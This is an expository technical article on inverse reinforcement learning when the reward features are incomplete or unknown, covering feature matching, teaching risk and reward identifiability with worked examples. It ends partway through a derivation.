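# Learning reward functions from expert demonstrations when the true features are unknown

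## Inferring a reward when the features are given

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, usually a skilled person's. A reward function gives a number to each situation an agent can be in, and the agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the reverse problem of finding behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function.

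The approach is attractive when a task is easier to show than to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane position and much else. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could write this trade-off down. Recording a few minutes of someone's driving is an easier way to infer it.

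Most IRL methods also need a list of features, the measurable quantities on which the reward may depend, such as the distance to the nearest car. A designer normally supplied this list in 2004, and according to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), this is still typical. But real lists are often incomplete, and for some tasks nobody has one. How much this matters depends on how the standard problem uses features when the designer has chosen them correctly.

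### The standard problem

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk to someone, and an open laptop is in the way. The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the positions of the arm, cup and laptop), actions (small movements of the arm), transition probabilities (the chance of each next state given the current state and action), a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the average total discounted reward it collects, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

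In IRL, the learner (the system that infers the reward) usually knows all of this except the reward. Instead, it has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from an expert.

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. A feature map φ turns each state s into k numbers between 0 and 1, and k weights w set how much each of them counts:

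R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

For the cup, let φ₁ be 1 when the cup is above the laptop and 0 otherwise, and let φ₂ be 1 at every step until the person has the coffee. Both weights should be negative, since risking a spill and delaying the coffee are bad. The learner has to infer their relative size.

A weighted sum makes the value of a policy easy to split up. With sₜ for the state at step t, and E for the average over everything that might happen under the policy,

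value of π = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

Substituting the definition of the reward gives the second expression. Moving w outside the average gives the third, which is valid because the weights are the same at every step. The remaining factor, μ(π), is a list of k numbers called the policy's feature expectations. Each number is the discounted total of one feature that the policy accumulates on average. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value for any weights.

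For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot has two routes. The direct route takes three steps, and the cup is above the laptop on the second step. The detour takes five steps and stays clear of the laptop.

| Route | μ₁ (above laptop) | μ₂ (delay) | Value if w = (−0.8, −0.2) | Value if w = (−0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.90 | 2.71 | −1.26 | −1.81 |
| Detour | 0 | 4.10 | −0.82 | −2.05 |

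If both weights are negative, an expert who takes the detour shows that the penalty for a step above the laptop is more than about 1.5 times the penalty for a step of delay. Every pair of negative weights above that ratio is consistent with the choice, and so are weights of zero, which make all routes equally good.

### Matching the expert without knowing the weights

Abbeel and Ng responded to this ambiguity by doing without the true weights. Let μ_E stand for the expert's feature expectations, which the learner estimates by averaging over the demonstrations. Suppose the learner then finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of μ_E. Measured by the expert's own unknown weights w*, the difference in value between the two is

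|w*·μ(π̃) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖w*‖ε

Here ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, and the first inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) holds because a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. Abbeel and Ng scaled the reward so that ‖w*‖ is at most 1, which makes the loss at most ε. Since the learner never uses w*, the guarantee covers every weighting of the listed features. If the reward also depends on something outside the list, the guarantee no longer applies, and the possible loss grows with the size of the omitted part.

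To find a matching policy, their algorithm first finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats both steps until the widest margin is at most ε. Some mixture of the collected policies, which picks one at random at the start of each run, then matches the expert closely enough.

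Abbeel and Ng tried this in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm worked from 15 features describing the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car ahead or behind. The algorithm reproduced every style, as judged by eye. The weight on collisions had the correct sign both in the careful style (−0.077) and in a style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible (+0.234). But the guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng stated that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward.

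### Experts who do not always choose the best action

Many different policies can match the same feature expectations, and people do not act optimally every time. Later methods deal with both difficulties by assuming a soft-optimal expert, for whom better actions are exponentially more likely but no action is impossible:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

The sum runs over all the actions b available in state s. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and continuing in the same soft-optimal way afterwards. It satisfies

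Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), with V(s) = σ log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

where p(s′|s,a) is the transition probability and V is a smoothed version of "the value of the best action". The number σ, the temperature, sets how noisy the expert is. If the robot's only decision is which route to take, then under the first set of weights in the table a soft-optimal expert takes the detour 61% of the time at σ = 1 and 99% of the time at σ = 0.1.

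Economists use the same formula for a different reason. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and compare the two interpretations. In machine learning, the expert receives a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread over the actions, so the expert chooses at random. In economics, the expert always picks the single best action, but each action carries an extra payoff that the expert can see and the observer cannot. An action that looks like a mistake may therefore be a sensible response to something missing from the data. If the extra payoffs follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, independently at each step, the expert's actions appear to the observer with exactly the probabilities above.

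The standard way to fit weights to such an expert comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's feature expectations, they choose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preferences beyond those that the match requires. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path in this distribution is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The best weights are those that make the demonstrations most probable, and the slope of the log-probability L with respect to the weights is simple:

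∇L(w) = μ_E − μ(π_w)

where π_w is the soft-optimal policy for the current weights. In each round the learner solves for that policy, computes its feature expectations and compares them with the expert's. It raises the weight of any feature of which the expert has more, and lowers the weight of any feature of which the expert has less. Once the differences reach zero, the feature expectations match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

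Before the first update for the coffee robot, both weights are zero and the learner is equally likely to take either route, so its feature expectations are 0.45 for the laptop and 3.40 for delay. For an expert who always takes the detour, they are 0 and 4.10. The update correctly lowers the weight on being above the laptop, but it also raises the weight on delay, as if the expert preferred to be slow. This happens because the slower route on this desk is also the one that avoids the laptop. Demonstrations on other desks, including some with no laptop, would separate the effects of the two features.

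The 2008 method needs a correction when actions have uncertain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the entropy of whole paths includes randomness from the environment as well as from the expert's choices, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable and possibly risky results. The corrected version counts only the randomness in each action, given what the expert knows at that moment. Gleave and Toyer describe it as the most popular formulation of IRL. Its update rule for the weights has the same form as in the 2008 method.

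### What the list of features contributes

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, where the road network had more than 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and fitted 22 weights and a small fixed penalty per segment, rather than a separate reward for every segment. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips. On the remaining 7,403 trips, given only the start and the destination, its predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's on average. This is a modest gain over the 72% from assuming that drivers take the fastest route, but the weights could be learned from a small sample and applied to streets that no driver in the sample had used.

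Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of a few given features helps partly by ruling out other rewards. Without this restriction, any function of state and action could be the reward. As Rawat and Rust point out, the learner could then set each action's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. At a temperature of 1, this reward fits soft-optimal behaviour perfectly, but it is useless because it only restates the behaviour.

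A shorter list also reduces the number of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng proved that

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1−γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the expert's performance with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula contains the number of features k but not the number of states. It is very cautious: with 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 it gives about 19,000 demonstrations, while the driving experiment used one per style. The dependence on k does show up in practice, though. In a grid-world test with 64 features, the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng told it in advance which features carried any reward. For comparison, the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, a model of route preferences for Google Maps, has 360 million parameters and drew on 110 million trips.

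Features also allow a learned reward to apply in new settings. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If the robot copies actions, it learns to turn right at a certain junction, but not what to do at a junction the expert never visited. If it learns that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through unfamiliar streets.

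Abbeel and Ng note that a weighted sum of features can represent any reward if every state-action pair has its own feature. This avoids omitting a relevant feature, but k then equals the number of state-action pairs. The learner therefore needs correspondingly many demonstrations, and a weight learned for one pair gives no information about the reward for another.

### How features can be unknown

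*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) formally defines IRL with incomplete features. The learner is given a Markov decision process without its reward, and either demonstrations or the expert's policy. The reward is a function f(φ) of a set of features, but the learner is given an incomplete set. The task is to find both the features and the reward function that best explain the behaviour. In standard IRL with a linear reward, only the weights are unknown.

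Features can be missing in different ways, which need different remedies. Sometimes the learner has the right components but not the right combination. Suppose its features record whether the cup is full and whether it is above the laptop. If the expert minds only a full cup above the laptop, no weighted sum of the two features can express that. The learner has to construct the combination by searching over logical or other non-linear functions of the features it already has.

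In other cases the information is in the data, but nobody has turned it into a feature. For example, a robot's camera image may show the laptop on the desk even though the robot's feature list doesn't include distance to the laptop. That distance could be computed from the pixels, but the set of possible functions of the pixels is enormous, and a few demonstrations do little to narrow it down.

The hardest case is when the expert used information that nobody recorded. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hospital where doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, conventional IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. Arora and Doshi's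 definition does not help, because it takes the set of states as given, and no function of the recorded state can recover a measurement missing from it. Perfect doctors with a missing measurement and fallible doctors with a complete record would produce the same data, so the choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the doctors or the record more. Benac and colleagues place more trust in the doctors.

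## What a missing feature costs the learner

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee fails when the reward depends on a feature outside the list. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018), Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla worked out how much performance the learner can then lose. They kept the reward R(s) = w\*·φ(s) and scaled the true weights w\* to length 1. Their learner receives Aφ(s) instead of the k true features φ(s), where A is a matrix with k columns and one row for each feature the learner has. They call A the learner's worldview.

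The simplest worldview drops some features and keeps the rest. The coffee robot's first true feature was being above the laptop and its second was delay, so A = (0 1) describes a robot that registers only delay. A worldview can also merge features, as with A = (1 1), where the robot registers only their sum.

The learner's features for judging reward are incomplete, but it can still tell the states apart and plan its moves, unlike a learner working from the hospital records of Benac and colleagues, where a measurement was missing altogether. This learner matches feature expectations as before, but in its reduced view. It looks for a policy π_L for which Aμ(π_L) is close to Aμ(π_E), where π_E is the expert's policy.

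### A corridor with one visible cell

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row. The agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step, turning back at either end. The rewards, from left to right, are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each cell has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise, but the learner has only the feature for the middle cell.

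The best policy goes right as fast as possible and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. The worst policy is its mirror image, which goes left and then alternates between cells 1 and 2. Under either policy, the agent visits the middle cell once, at step 0, 1 or 2, if it starts there or on the side it is leaving, and never if it starts on the other side. Both policies therefore have the same discounted count for the middle cell, (1 + γ + γ²)/5, and the learner cannot distinguish them.

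The expert can improve the worst case by demonstrating a worse policy, which goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4. Only one other deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same cell) has the same count, and it alternates between cells 2 and 3. With γ = 0.9 and the rewards as listed above, the outcomes are:

| Demonstrated policy | Middle-cell count | Value if the learner copies it | Value if the learner adopts the mirror image |
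|---|---|---|---|
| Best (cells 4 and 5) | 0.54 | 6.20 | −6.20 |
| Cautious (cells 3 and 4) | 4.65 | 2.09 | −2.09 |

The cautious demonstration cuts the most reward the learner could earn by two-thirds, and its largest possible loss by the same amount. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the learner chooses between policies that its features can't distinguish. A maximum-entropy learner would treat left and right alike, so its average reward would be zero after either demonstration.

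### Teaching risk

The kernel of A is the set of directions in feature space that A maps to zero. If two policies differ only along these directions, the learner sees no difference between them. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk ρ as the length of the part of w\* that lies in the kernel:

ρ(A; w\*) = ‖Pw\*‖

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the kernel. The risk is 0 if the learner's features can express the whole reward and 1 if they can express none of it. In the corridor, the kernel contains every vector whose third entry is zero. Since w\* is such a vector, the risk is 1.

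When A only drops features, ρ² is the sum of the squares of the dropped weights. Scaling the coffee robot's weights of (−0.8, −0.2) to length 1 gives (−0.97, −0.24), so the robot's teaching risk is 0.97 without the laptop feature and 0.24 without the delay feature. If the robot registers only the sum of the two features, the risk is 0.51.

Now suppose that the learner matches the expert perfectly in its own view, and let Δ = μ(π_E) − μ(π_L) be the difference in true feature expectations. Then the loss has a simple bound:

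AΔ = 0, so Δ lies in the kernel and w\*·Δ = (Pw\*)·Δ

|w\*·Δ| = |(Pw\*)·Δ| ≤ ‖Pw\*‖ ‖Δ‖ = ρ‖Δ‖

The rest of w\* is perpendicular to the kernel, so it drops out of the product with Δ. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz again.

This bound can be close to the real loss. For the best policy in the corridor and its mirror image, the bound is 8.30 in units of the scaled reward, and the actual gap is 7.85. The bound equals the loss when Δ points along the hidden part of w\*. This happens if the coffee robot registers only delay and has two five-step routes, one that avoids the laptop and one that passes above it on the second step. If the expert takes the first route and the robot takes the second, the loss is 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.87, which equals the bound.

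In practice a learner matches the expert only approximately. Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues covers this case. If ‖AΔ‖ < ε, then

|w\*·Δ| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w\*) · diam μ(Π)

The matching error ε is the distance between the expert's and the learner's feature expectations as the learner sees them. σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any vector perpendicular to its kernel. It corrects for scale, because a small visible error can correspond to a large true one if the learner sees a feature in very small units. The diameter diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and it replaces the unknown ‖Δ‖.

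The proof splits Δ into a part inside the kernel and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has length less than ε/σ(A), and it adds at most its length to the learner's loss because w\* has length 1. The part inside the kernel adds at most ρ times its length, and that length cannot exceed the diameter. With a complete set of features, A is the identity matrix, σ(A) is 1 and ρ is 0, so the bound reduces to Abbeel and Ng's bound of ε.

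More demonstrations help the learner reduce ε but do not affect ρ. A learner with a missing feature can therefore match the expert more and more accurately, but its guarantee cannot improve beyond ρ times the diameter.

### Whether the expert's behaviour looks wrong

It would help if a learner could tell from the demonstrations that a feature is missing. Proposition 1 of Haug and colleagues seems to offer this. If the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal expert looks suboptimal under every reward that the learner can express. (One has to exclude the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good.)

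To see why in two dimensions, suppose that the feature expectations of all possible policies fill a disc, and that the learner sees only the horizontal coordinate. The best policy is the point of the disc farthest in the direction of w\*. Unless w\* is exactly horizontal, this is neither the leftmost nor the rightmost point. But every reward the learner can express is highest at one of those two points, so some other policy always looks better than the expert's.

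The argument requires the set of feature expectations to have a smooth boundary, as the disc does, and Haug and colleagues state this as an assumption. Finite Markov decision processes do not satisfy it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. They show that in a finite process these discounted frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. Feature expectations are a linear function of the frequencies, so they form a polytope too. A corner can be the best point for a range of reward directions, so an expert at a corner may still look optimal after the learner has lost part of the reward.

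The conclusion of Proposition 1 still holds in the corridor. The middle-cell count ranges from 0.20 to 4.65 across policies, and the expert's is 0.54, so the expert should visit the cell more if it were good and less if it were bad. The conclusion fails for the coffee robot with its original two routes. A robot that registers only delay can explain the expert's detour perfectly with a reward for being slow, although its teaching risk is 0.97. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the feature list is complete.

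Haug and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, without using the smooth boundary. For some reward that the learner can express, the expert falls short of the apparent optimum by at most

diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. A small teaching risk thus guarantees that a good expert looks nearly optimal to the learner. Above a risk of about 0.71, the bound is larger than any difference the learner could possibly see, so it carries no information.

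### Teaching features greedily

Demonstrations alone cannot lower the teaching risk, so Haug and colleagues also let the expert teach features. Teaching a feature adds a row to A. This could mean installing a sensor on a robot or pointing out a quantity that a human learner had overlooked. An expert who could teach any feature would teach the reward itself, w\*·φ(s), and the risk would fall to zero in one step. Haug and colleagues prevent this by limiting the expert to a fixed set of teachable features.

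In each round of the algorithm, the expert adds the feature that lowers the teaching risk the most, and the learner then matches the expert's feature expectations again with the new feature included. If the learner has some of the true features and the expert can teach the others, the expert adds the missing feature with the largest weight.

The 2018 experiments used small simulated grids in the style of Abbeel and Ng. The largest had 20 × 20 cells, grouped into 100 blocks of 2 × 2, each with its own feature and a random weight. To test the teaching risk, Haug and colleagues gave learners random worldviews with between 1 and 100 features and had them match an optimal expert. The learners' performance varied less as the risk fell, in line with the theory. But many learners performed well at fairly high risk, and Haug and colleagues concluded that the bound in Theorem 1 is in general too conservative.

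High risk mattered less when the discount factor was close to 1. Haug and colleagues explain that a learner with plenty of time needs to know only one rewarding place, even a distant one. With heavy discounting, it has to find good places quickly, so it needs to recognise more of them.

Some of the slack comes from relationships between the features. The agent is always in exactly one block, so the 100 feature expectations add up to 1/(1 − γ). A learner that lacks one block's feature but matches the other 99 therefore matches the missing one too. It loses nothing, yet its teaching risk equals the size of that block's weight. Karwowski and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare two rewards by first removing the parts of each that cannot affect the ranking of policies, then measuring the angle between what remains. The angle is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the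 same order.

To test the teaching algorithm, Haug and colleagues drew 70 random teachable features for each of 100 random grids with 100 true features, and compared three ways of choosing what to teach:

| Choice of the next feature | What the expert must know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Nothing | Clearly worst |
| Largest fall in teaching risk | True weights and the learner's worldview | Much better than random |
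| Best performance after retraining | The same, plus the learner's algorithm | Slightly better still, but very slow |

Choosing by performance is slow because the expert has to simulate the learner's training for every remaining feature. The simulation can also be wrong, because a real learner may settle on a different policy from the simulated one if the two look the same in its view, as in the corridor. The teaching risk depends only on w\* and the kernel of A, so the expert does not need to know how the learner matches features.

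In a smaller grid with 25 features, a few blocks had high rewards and a few were obstacles that carried penalties. The algorithm usually taught the feature of one of these blocks first.

### Demonstrations for a limited learner

In the corridor, the best demonstration for the learner was not the expert's best policy. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) later found the same effect for learners that have all the reward features but also have their own preferences or constraints. In one example, an agent collects stars worth 1.0 and pluses worth 0.9, and the best policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. The learner cannot follow this policy because it has a strict limit on how often it may be near certain green cells. If it matches the policy as closely as the limit allows, it earns less than it would from the best policy it can follow. An expert who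 knows the limit does better by demonstrating that achievable policy instead. The rewards in this work are still weighted sums of known features.

Robotics researchers have applied the idea to neural networks, usually with a program trained in simulation as the expert. The expert may use exact positions while the learner has only a camera. The learner is worse off here than in the corridor, because it cannot tell some states apart at all. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) penalised the expert during training for entering states where the learner could not predict its actions. In one test, a maze, the learner could not distinguish lava from safe path. The expert learned to walk around the maze, which the learner could copy.

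In a drone test, the experts avoided obstacles in over 98% of runs, but learners that copied an ordinary expert's actions succeeded in 5%. When the expert had learned to keep obstacles in the camera's view, the learners succeeded in 46%.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, restrict the expert more directly. They learn a shared representation that is meant to keep only the information available to both expert and learner, and train the expert to act on that alone. In a grid where the learner sees just the three cells in front of it, its success rate was 100%, compared with 74% for the method of Messikommer and colleagues and 12% for simple copying. When Mammadov and colleagues repeated the experiments with learners that received the expert's observations, the older methods matched or came close to the expert, which supports the view that missing information had caused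 their failures. Mammadov and colleagues do not prove that the learner can always reproduce the expert's policy.

These robotics methods copy behaviour rather than infer a reward. They also need an expert that engineers can retrain using a known reward, so they do not apply directly to human demonstrators.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Haug and colleagues left nonlinear rewards to future work. In a finite problem, the definition of teaching risk applies to them unchanged if there is one true feature per state, as in the corridor, and A describes whatever features the learner computes from the state. But the definition still requires a learner that combines fixed features linearly, which excludes a neural network that develops its own features during training.

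Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, extended the matching guarantee to much broader classes of reward functions. Their learner keeps its average difference from the expert below ε per step for every function in a chosen class, so over T steps it loses at most an amount proportional to εT. But the true reward has to belong to the class, and the bound has no term like ρ for a reward outside it.

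Choosing a very large class makes it harder to generalise from few demonstrations. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, analysed learners that use a neural network to tell their own behaviour from the expert's. They found that a richer class of networks is still needed to close the gap in performance. A network that gives the same output for every input cannot distinguish any two policies, which puts the learner in the same position as a teaching risk of 1.

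Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) propose a measure of mismatch for learned features in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. They take the linear map that best reproduces the human's features from the robot's, add up the remaining squared errors, and penalise the number of robot features to discourage irrelevant ones. Both sets of features can be arbitrary functions of what the human and the robot each observe. Because the measure does not use w\*, it cannot distinguish a serious omission from a trivial one. Someone must also obtain the human's features, for instance by asking for labels.

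Losses can be much larger when an agent maximises an incomplete reward instead of matching an expert. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied an agent whose stated objective omits some of the things a person values. Everything the person values draws on the same limited resources, so the agent keeps shifting them away from whatever the objective omits. The paper gives conditions under which pursuing any fixed incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off without limit, provided the omitted quantities can fall far enough. In Haug and colleagues' setting, by contrast, the possible loss is finite because discounting limits how far apart two policies can be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did not study demonstrations, but a learner that infers an incomplete reward and then pursues it in a new setting faces the same danger.

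### Who can compute the risk

A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) asked how anyone could compute the teaching risk in practice, since people usually turn to IRL when w\* is unknown. In Haug and colleagues' model, the expert computes it, using the true features, their weights and the learner's worldview. The learner cannot compute it because it lacks the true weights and features. A human expert who cannot write the weights down, as Abbeel and Ng could not for their own driving, could not compute it either.

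## How far demonstrations determine the reward

Teaching risk measures the harm when the true reward lies outside the learner's features. But even a learner that can represent every possible reward and has unlimited demonstrations cannot tell which reward the expert has, because many different rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, possibly up to changes that do not matter.

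Adding a constant to the reward at every step usually does not change which policy is optimal, because the expert collects it whatever happens. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that this holds only when the expert cannot influence how long the task lasts. The coffee robot's task ends on delivery, so an extra 0.2 for every step until then would cancel a delay penalty of 0.2. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A factor above 1 makes a soft-optimal expert less noisy, and a factor below 1 makes it noisier, but a learner that does not know the temperature σ cannot detect this, since multiplying both the reward and σ by the same factor leaves the policy unchanged.

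### One policy, many rewards

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a given soft-optimal expert. Their learner knows the policy π exactly, as well as the transition probabilities, γ and σ. The reward R(s,a) may depend on both the state and the action. For a soft-optimal expert, the logarithm of the policy satisfies

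σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), with Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

where the average is over the next state s′. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy and the value function V, which the learner does not know. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues states that any function v can take the place of V. For each v, exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal and has v as its value function:

R(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

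It is easy to check that v fits. Under this reward, taking action a and then continuing with value v is worth R(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] = σ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the definition of the soft value gives

σ log Σ_a π(a|s) exp(v(s)/σ) = v(s)

because the probabilities add up to 1. Cao and colleagues complete the proof by showing that no other function satisfies the same equation.

With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy π gives k − 1 independent numbers per state, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves n numbers free, one value v(s) for each state. More demonstrations improve the estimate of π but do not reduce the number of free values. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

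The added term v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is a form of potential shaping. At each step, it adds v(s) to the reward and subtracts γE[v(s′)]. At the next step it adds v(s′), which discounting reduces to γv(s′), and on average this cancels the earlier subtraction. Over the whole run, the expected discounted reward changes only by v of the starting state, whatever the agent does, so the term does not affect behaviour.

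### A place or a button

Suppose an expert steers a robot between two cells with two buttons. The left button moves the robot to the left cell, or keeps it there, and the right button does the same for the right cell. With γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the expert presses the right button 71% of the time in both cells. Two rewards explain this equally well:

| Robot is in | Button | Robot goes to | Place reward | Button reward |
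|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left cell | Left | Left cell | 0 | 0 |
| Left cell | Right | Right cell | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right cell | Left | Left cell | 1 | 0 |
| Right cell | Right | Right cell | 1 | 0.9 |

Under the place reward, the robot earns 1 for being in the right cell. Pressing the right button puts it there one step later, so the press is worth 0.9 after discounting. Under the button reward, pressing the right button earns 0.9 immediately and does not affect later rewards. In both cases the right button is better by 0.9, so the expert presses it with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9) = 0.71. The two rewards differ by potential shaping with v = 0 in the left cell and v = −1 in the right cell.

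Suppose someone swaps the wiring, so that the left button leads to the right cell and the right button to the left cell. An expert with the place reward switches to pressing the left button 71% of the time, while an expert with the button reward still presses the right button 71% of the time and so usually sends the robot to the left cell. A learner that inferred the button reward and maximised it would always press the right button and send the robot to the left cell, which is the worst possible policy if the expert cared about the place.

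The shaping no longer cancels because the button reward contains an average over the old transitions. If the shaping term depended on the cell the robot actually reached, the two rewards would still agree after the swap. Apart from a constant, the button reward is also the logarithm of the expert's policy, the reward Rawat and Rust described as merely restating the behaviour.

### What a feature list adds

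A list of features can remove this freedom. Let Φ be a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each of d features, so that the reward is Φw. Let Bv stand for the nk numbers v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. Substituting Φw for the reward in Theorem 1 gives a system of linear equations:

Φw − Bv = σ log π

The unknowns are the d weights and the n values. Suppose that two pairs, (w, v) and (w′, v′), both solve the system. Subtracting one solution from the other gives

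Φ(w − w′) = B(v − v′)

The left side is a reward that the features can express, and the right side is a shaping term. If zero is the only vector that is both, both sides are zero. Then w = w′ if the columns of Φ are independent, and v = v′ because the columns of B are independent when γ is below 1. Conversely, if the columns of Φ are dependent, or if the features can express a non-zero shaping term, no solution is unique.

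The weights are therefore unique exactly when the columns of Φ are linearly independent and their span shares only the zero vector with the shaping subspace (the set of all Bv). This requires d to be at most n(k − 1), the number of independent probabilities in the policy. *Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) gives linear-algebra conditions for several kinds of identifiability in finite-horizon tasks.

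With a single feature for being in the right cell, the button example has the unique solution w = 1. With a single feature for pressing the right button, the unique solution is w = 0.9. If the learner has both features, any weights that satisfy

0.9 · w_place + w_button = 0.9

fit the policy perfectly. Each feature alone meets the condition, but one unit of the place feature minus 0.9 units of the button feature is a shaping term. A short list therefore makes the answer unique without making it right. A learner that has only the button feature finds one reward, fits the data exactly and fails when the wiring changes.

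A common restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state, which rules out the button reward. Cao and colleagues found exactly when this restriction determines the reward up to a constant, clarifying an imprecise condition from earlier work on adversarial IRL, a neural-network method. When each action has only one possible outcome, two states count as linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state. A state-only reward is then identifiable up to a constant if and only if chains of these links connect all the states.

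The five-cell corridor of Haug and colleagues fails this test. The agent can only move from odd-numbered cells to even-numbered ones and from even-numbered cells to odd-numbered ones, so no link connects the two groups. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of cells 1, 3 and 5 and subtracting 1 from cells 2 and 4 does not change the agent's behaviour, because the agent alternates between the two groups whatever it does, and the discounted loss on the next step cancels each gain of 0.9. Even a learner with a separate feature for every cell could not recover this reward. If the agent could also stay where it is, the two groups would be linked and the ambiguity would disappear.

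### When the features must be learned too

If the learner has to find Φ as well as w, another ambiguity appears. For any invertible d × d matrix M,

Φw = (ΦM)(M⁻¹w)

so the learner can replace the features by ΦM and the weights by M⁻¹w without changing the reward. For the coffee robot with weights of −0.8 on being above the laptop and −0.2 on delay, one could use the sum and the difference of the two features instead, with weights of −0.5 and −0.3. Behaviour stays the same in every environment, since the reward is the same function. But nobody could read the penalty for passing over the laptop directly from the new weights.

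A more serious problem is that a different Φ can have a different span, which can contain a different reward that fits the demonstrations. For any v, the learner can compute the whole right-hand side of Theorem 1, call the result a feature and give it a weight of 1, so all n numbers are free again. Preferring fewer features does not solve this, because the place reward and the button reward need one feature each. The learner can use the rank condition to check a supplied list of features, but not to show that the list is the right one.

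### Observing the expert under other conditions

Demonstrations from a different setting can distinguish rewards that predict the same behavior in the first. Suppose a second expert has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. Under the place reward, the right button is now better by only 0.5, so this expert presses it 62% of the time. Under the button reward, the expert still presses it 71% of the time.

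In general, let B₁ and B₂ be the shaping matrices for two experts with policies π₁ and π₂. If they share a reward, Theorem 1 gives two expressions for it, and setting them equal leads to

B₁v₁ − B₂v₂ = σ log π₂ − σ log π₁

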